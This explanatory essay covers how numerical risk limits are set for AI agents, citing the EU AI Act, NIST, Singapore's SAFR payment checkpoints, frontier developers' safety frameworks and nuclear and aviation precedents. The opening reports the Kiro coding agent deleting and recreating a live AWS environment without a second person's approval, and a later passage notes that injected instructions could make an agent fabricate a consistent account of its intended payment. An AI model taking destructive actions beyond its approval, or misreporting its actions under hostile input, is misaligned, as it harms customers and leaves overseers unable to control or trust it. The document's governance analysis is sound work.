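Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about what caused a December 2025 outage of AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one region of mainland China. The outage lasted about 13 hours, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*. The newspaper reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, make changes, and that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

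Amazon blames a person's error in setting up access controls, "not AI". Amazon has an interest in that explanation because it sells Kiro, while the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. An account in the AI Incident Database cites Amazon as saying that the engineers involved had broader permissions than expected. According to the same account, Kiro's actions did not trigger an existing approval requirement.

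Both versions are consistent with the same failure, in which the agent was allowed to change a live system without a second person's approval. Amazon has since begun requiring a colleague's review for access to live systems. This trigger depends on where a change takes effect, which software can check without estimating how risky the change is.

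## Laws, guidance and company frameworks: who sets the limits and how they are written

Amazon could impose its new review rule because it owned the systems involved. Laws and public guidance apply to many organisations at once, but they rarely give a numerical limit. They mostly require each organisation to set its own.

### The EU AI Act: bans, acceptable risk and human oversight

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act (2024) bans some uses of AI whatever their benefits, such as exploiting a person's age or disability to change their behaviour in harmful ways, or predicting solely from someone's profile or personality whether they will commit a crime. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. They mostly concern a system's purpose, so managers and lawyers apply them when deciding what to build or buy. Some leave room for argument. The ban on manipulation, for example, covers only techniques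 that cause or are likely to cause "significant harm", which the Act does not quantify.

The Act permits but regulates a longer list of "high-risk" uses, including hiring and credit scoring. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the system's developer, to reduce each risk as far as technically feasible. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act sets no acceptable level, so the provider makes that judgement, and for most of the listed uses it also assesses its own compliance. Article 9 also requires tests against "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand, so a company that sells credit-scoring software must choose an error threshold, which could be 1% or 5% if it can justify the figure.

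Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Its only numerical rule applies when a system identifies someone remotely from a face or other biometric data. At least two people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The article sets no minimum catch rate or maximum number of cases per reviewer. The experiments with reviewers showed that people with the power to refuse can still approve most of the dangerous requests they see. But Article 14 does require that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could reasonably ask for a measured catch rate as evidence.

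Most of the rules for high-risk AI were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The rules probably wouldn't cover the refund agent, because refunds aren't on the list of high-risk uses and the entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

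### Why NIST leaves the tolerance to the organisation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. It does not prescribe a level of tolerance, because acceptable risk depends on the use, organisations differ in their priorities and resources, and norms change. It asks each organisation to determine and document its own tolerance and manage risk accordingly. As the one exception, NIST says that if severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present, organisations should safely stop development and deployment until they can manage the risk.

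That definition suits a company that risks its own money. It fits less well when a lender's model can wrongly turn down applicants, because the lender is then deciding how much risk other people should bear. NIST asks organisations to collect and consider feedback from people outside the team, but the organisation still decides how much weight to give it.

### One payment under Singapore's SAFR

In July 2026 Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper on how to apply limits to a single action. Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa co-wrote it, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

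SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* lists four components:

- agent identity, which ties each proposed action to a registered agent
- a controls repository, which holds the institution's rules
- a disposition engine, which checks the action against those rules and selects an outcome
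- an audit log, which keeps a record that nobody can alter unnoticed

Suppose a furniture company lets an agent pay its suppliers, and the agent proposes to send $40,000 to a timber merchant that changed its bank details last week. The agent first submits a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The bank's software confirms the agent's identity and retrieves the relevant rules. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) explains that some rules are fixed checks, such as whether the agent is authorised to make the payment, while others assess the quality of its evidence and often produce only a probability.

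The disposition engine then takes account of five factors: reversibility, the amount of money, the severity of any effect on the customer, regulatory sensitivity, and whether anything is new or unusual. Here the amount is within the company's limit, but the account is new and the transfer would be hard to reverse. The engine escalates the payment, and an employee phones the merchant before deciding. The table shows how the bank might treat this payment and three others, with invented amounts:

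| Proposed payment | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 to a regular supplier | Auto-execute | The payment goes through |
| $20,000 to a regular supplier, at an odd hour | Observe | It goes through with a flag for monitoring |
| $40,000 to a changed account | Escalate | It waits for a person |
| $60,000, above the company's $50,000 limit | Deny | The bank refuses it |

"Observe" needs the most care, because no one reviews the payment until the money has gone. It suits payments that the bank can recover. It also gives the bank checked outcomes for automatic actions, which it needs to test its scores.

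Rajah & Tann Asia lists organisational policies, regulatory requirements, product rules and user mandates as sources of the limits. MAS plans trials in which agents manage companies' cash. Chia Der Jiun, who heads MAS, said that companies would set their agents' mandates, while banks would set the controls and the terms for accepting each instruction, according to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief*. In the example, a bank's $30,000 cap on agents' payments would override the company's $50,000 limit, and the timber merchant would have no say in either figure.

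SAFR also addresses weak escalation. Boksic quotes its criticism that escalation today is "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. If there is a deadline, the bank must decide what happens when nobody answers in time. Refusing payment by default would protect the company from fraud but leave an honest merchant unpaid.

Boksic says the paper acknowledges that hostile instructions could make an agent fabricate an internally consistent envelope. An independent record would help, though Boksic's employer sells software that records network traffic and so benefits from this argument. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR can be installed so that either the agent writes the envelope itself or a gateway intercepts the calls the agent sends to other systems. A gateway can at least compare the agent's account with the payment the agent requested.

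People outside the bank can't inspect these limits unless the bank discloses them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore proposes declaring what each agent may do, in addition to enforcing those limits in software. The merchant could then at least find out whether changed bank details trigger a review.

*MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that by October MAS had released an open-source version of SAFR for experiments. That month it also issued separate guidelines that do state what supervisors expect. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that boards and senior managers must set a clear risk appetite, the level of risk they are willing to take. The institution chooses this level, as with the EU's residual risk. The guidelines apply in stages from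 October 2027, and MAS will consult during 2027 on further guidance for agents.

### Checkpoints for agents in other industries

Singapore's guidance for agents outside finance is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator. IMDA advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and autonomy first, then define checkpoints that require a person's approval. It suggests checkpoints for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and behaviour that is unusual for the agent. Users can add their own, such as approval for purchases above an amount they choose.

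Ordinary software can enforce a spending limit, but an organisation has to define "high-stakes" and "unusual" for itself. Because the advice is voluntary, the organisation can make those definitions strict or loose.

A simpler rule avoids some of this work but creates more reviews. A control from Singapore's government technology agency, which LatticeFlow AI reproduces, calls for human approval before critical actions such as financial transactions, data deletion and external communications. Read literally, it would require a person to approve every $12 refund and every external email. An organisation that follows it will soon want exceptions for small payments, and will then have to choose an amount.

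### How frontier developers turn a tolerance into safeguards

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose models and try to limit catastrophes that haven't happened yet. Twelve have published safety frameworks, as they promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

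In the recommended method, a developer first states its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. It then chooses key risk indicators (measurable signs of danger) and pairs each with a key control indicator (a measurable standard for the safeguards). If a model reaches a risk indicator, the safeguards must meet the paired control indicator. If they can't, the developer pauses.

Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that its model helps someone cause $1 billion of damage in a cyberattack. Nobody can measure that chance directly, so the developer instead treats the model as dangerous once it solves half of the expert hacking tasks in a test. The developer estimates that such a model would carry a 1-in-100 risk without safeguards, so the safeguards must cut the risk at least a hundredfold.

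A requirement to stop 99% of attempts to get hacking help can still leave risk above the tolerance, because an attacker can try again. If 100 attempts are independent, at least one will succeed 63% of the time. The indicator should measure how many determined attackers eventually succeed, or the developer should also block accounts after a few attempts. Developers can find errors like this by working through how the pair of indicators relates to the tolerance.

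Stelling and colleagues found that no developer had published such a chain. None expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and all scored below 25% on defining tolerances. Some gave figures for severity. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's figures are at least ten times higher for deaths and a hundred times higher for damage, but without probabilities it isn't clear that xAI's limit is stricter.

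The risk indicators were also vague. Eight of the 12 developers scored 10% or less on numerical risk indicators, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". OpenAI gave one of the few measurable indicators, for AI that speeds up its own development. It is met when a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace is sustained for several months. No developer set a numerical standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

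Developers also kept the option of changing their limits. OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses that let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk "would be small" if another company had already released a dangerous model without equivalent protection. That may be true for each company separately, but if every company reasons this way, standards can fall without anyone deciding that the total risk is acceptable. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company dropped from the final version. Grok 4, which xAI released between the two versions, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

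Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. They measure written commitments rather than conduct, so a careful company with a short document would score poorly. Scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI, which produced the assessment, had helped write the third-placed framework, that of the Emirati company G42. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, so its score applies to the previous version.

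According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Developers can break a precise promise more easily than a vague one, so the law could discourage them from setting the numerical limits that would make it enforceable. A regulator could counter this by requiring every framework to include certain figures.

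### Risk thresholds or capability thresholds

A developer can set its limit on the risk itself or on what the model can do. In the example, the 1-in-10,000 chance is a risk threshold and the hacking test is a capability threshold.

Stelling and colleagues give two reasons to state the risk explicitly. A company that doesn't state its tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily examine it. A stated figure also makes it obvious when the company later accepts more risk. Risk thresholds also respond to changes outside the model. If hacking tools become cheaper or a model gains ten times as many users, the risk can rise while its test scores stay the same. Ten of the 12 developers scored 10% or less on tracking such changes.

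The case for capability thresholds is that developers can test capabilities now, whereas estimates of rare catastrophes are poor. If experts' estimates range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, a limit of 1 in 10,000 doesn't settle whether to release a model. The developer could choose the expert whose estimate suits it, and the precise number would make the decision look better founded than it was.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the 2024 paper that warned about the incentive to produce low estimates, recommends that developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Similarly, companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models define risk levels by a model's capabilities and may add risk estimates.

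This seems the best arrangement while estimates are so uncertain, provided the developer publishes the estimates and their range. A poor estimate is still useful if it shows outsiders which assumption matters most.

### Numerical limits in nuclear power and aviation

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals for nuclear plants after a public consultation. One goal is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living nearby already face. That limit comes to about a 1-in-2-million chance of death per person per year. Because the added risk is hard to estimate, the Commission's staff also use a benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

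Engineers estimate compliance by listing events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, and tracing which pumps, valves and operators would then have to fail. They take the probability of each failure from operating records where they can, then add up the probabilities of the sequences that end in core damage.

The operating record provides a rough check. Power reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so a rate of one per 10,000 reactor-years would mean about two damaged cores. Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five. The reactors differed in design and most were outside US regulation, so this doesn't refute the US estimates. But three of the five were at Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled equipment that was supposed to provide independent protection.

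Aviation regulators in the US and Europe based their limit for catastrophic system failures on the accident record. Large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of those, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that systems could cause a catastrophe in about 100 ways and divided the total equally among them, which limits each to one per billion flight hours.

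Manufacturers cannot test for a rate as low as one failure in a billion flight hours, since the rule of three would require 3 billion hours without a failure, so they calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If a component fails once in 100,000 hours and has an independent, equally reliable backup, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables the backup, such as a fire, the rate is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the limit. European rules therefore also forbid any design in which a single failure, however unlikely, could cause a catastrophe.

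This industry is known for numerical limits, but its regulators use rules about process for software, which is a useful example for AI. They require stricter development and testing for software whose failure would do more harm. They don't ask manufacturers for the probability of a programming error, because nobody can estimate it reliably.

AI developers lack most of what engineers need to calculate the risk of failure. A pump's failure rate stays roughly constant for years, but a model's can change with an update or a new prompt. An agent doesn't have separate parts with known failure rates that engineers could combine. Two reviewers built on the same model may miss the same problems, so multiplying their miss rates would understate the risk. Attackers also deliberately look for requests that a classifier misses, whereas failures in pumps and valves are usually accidental.

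Governments could supply some of the missing conditions sooner, because those conditions are institutional. Airlines in most countries must report serious incidents, and a manufacturer can't sell a new airliner until a regulator approves the design. If companies had to report agents' serious failures along with the number of actions the agents took, regulators could start to calculate base rates of serious failure for common tasks such as payments and file deletion.

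### Who should decide when the risks fall on different people

The developer of an agent knows most about how the model fails. The company that deploys the agent knows what a mistaken refund costs, and a user knows which files can't be replaced. None of them bears all the losses. Including the customer's loss in the refund example raised the refusal threshold from 3.7% to 67%.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive gives different limits for workers and the public in its guidance on industrial risks. It treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that workers should have to tolerate, and 1 in 10,000 as the most for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. Workers are paid and have some choice about the job, while people living near a plant may get no wage from it and have no choice about the risk.

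The same reasoning suggests that people may loosen a limit on an agent if it protects only themselves, but not if it protects someone else. A programmer could let an agent delete files in a personal project without asking first. The programmer's employer would decide about shared code, and neither could waive a limit that protects customers' medical records. A regulator or an industry body should set the limits that protect people who have no contract with anyone involved, since those people can't negotiate or go elsewhere.

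One objection is that everyone's restrictions combined could make agents useless. If the developer, the bank and the customer each add a safety margin, the system may refuse many harmless payments, which also harms third parties such as the merchants waiting for their money. This is a reason to count false alarms as harm when setting each limit, but it doesn't justify leaving the decision to whoever profits from automation.

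### Accountability when the threshold was met

If a threshold allows for some misses, some will happen even when every control works as planned. The company should decide in advance who bears the losses, since nobody will have broken a rule.

Singapore has set rules for one kind of loss, money stolen through phishing scams. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) describes a requirement that banks block or hold transfers when more than half the money in an account with at least S$50,000 would leave within 24 hours. The bank must then get confirmation from the customer or send a notification. If the bank and the telecoms company have both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. The threshold therefore helps determine both which transfers are reviewed and who bears the loss. A thief could empty an account holding S$49,000 without triggering this duty, though the bank would still have others.

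The UK chose differently for scams in which a customer is tricked into making the payment. Since October 2024, the two banks involved have had to split the cost of reimbursing most individual victims, up to £85,000, even if the banks' checks met every standard. This gives banks a reason to look for fraud that thresholds miss. But customers have less reason to be careful, and honest ones may face more delays.

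Neither scheme was designed for a customer's own AI agent that misreads an instruction. In November 2026, Chia asked, "If agents transact incorrectly or beyond their instruction, who bears responsibility?" Under MAS's guidelines, a bank remains accountable for AI in its own services even if another company built it, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. This leaves open who bears losses caused by an agent that the customer brought.

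A company can also meet a numerical limit because it relied on a wrong assumption. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing rated an unintended activation as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem quickly, so the 1-in-a-billion limit didn't apply. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's tests hadn't reproduced the many alerts pilots would face at once when a faulty sensor activated the software. An agent's review threshold relies on a similar assumption, its catch rate, and whoever approves the threshold should have to show where that figure came from.

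To find out which step failed, investigators need to know what the limits were at the time. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) recommends that firms record the thresholds in force, the exact tool inputs and the model settings, and that they reauthorise an agent whenever its underlying model changes. With those records, an investigator can tell a miss that the company had agreed to tolerate from one that followed an unapproved change. SAFR's audit log, as Boksic describes it, would hold the agent's mandate, the rules applied and the basis for each outcome. It would not show why the furniture company had chosen $50,000, so the company should separately record who chose that figure and which losses they counted.
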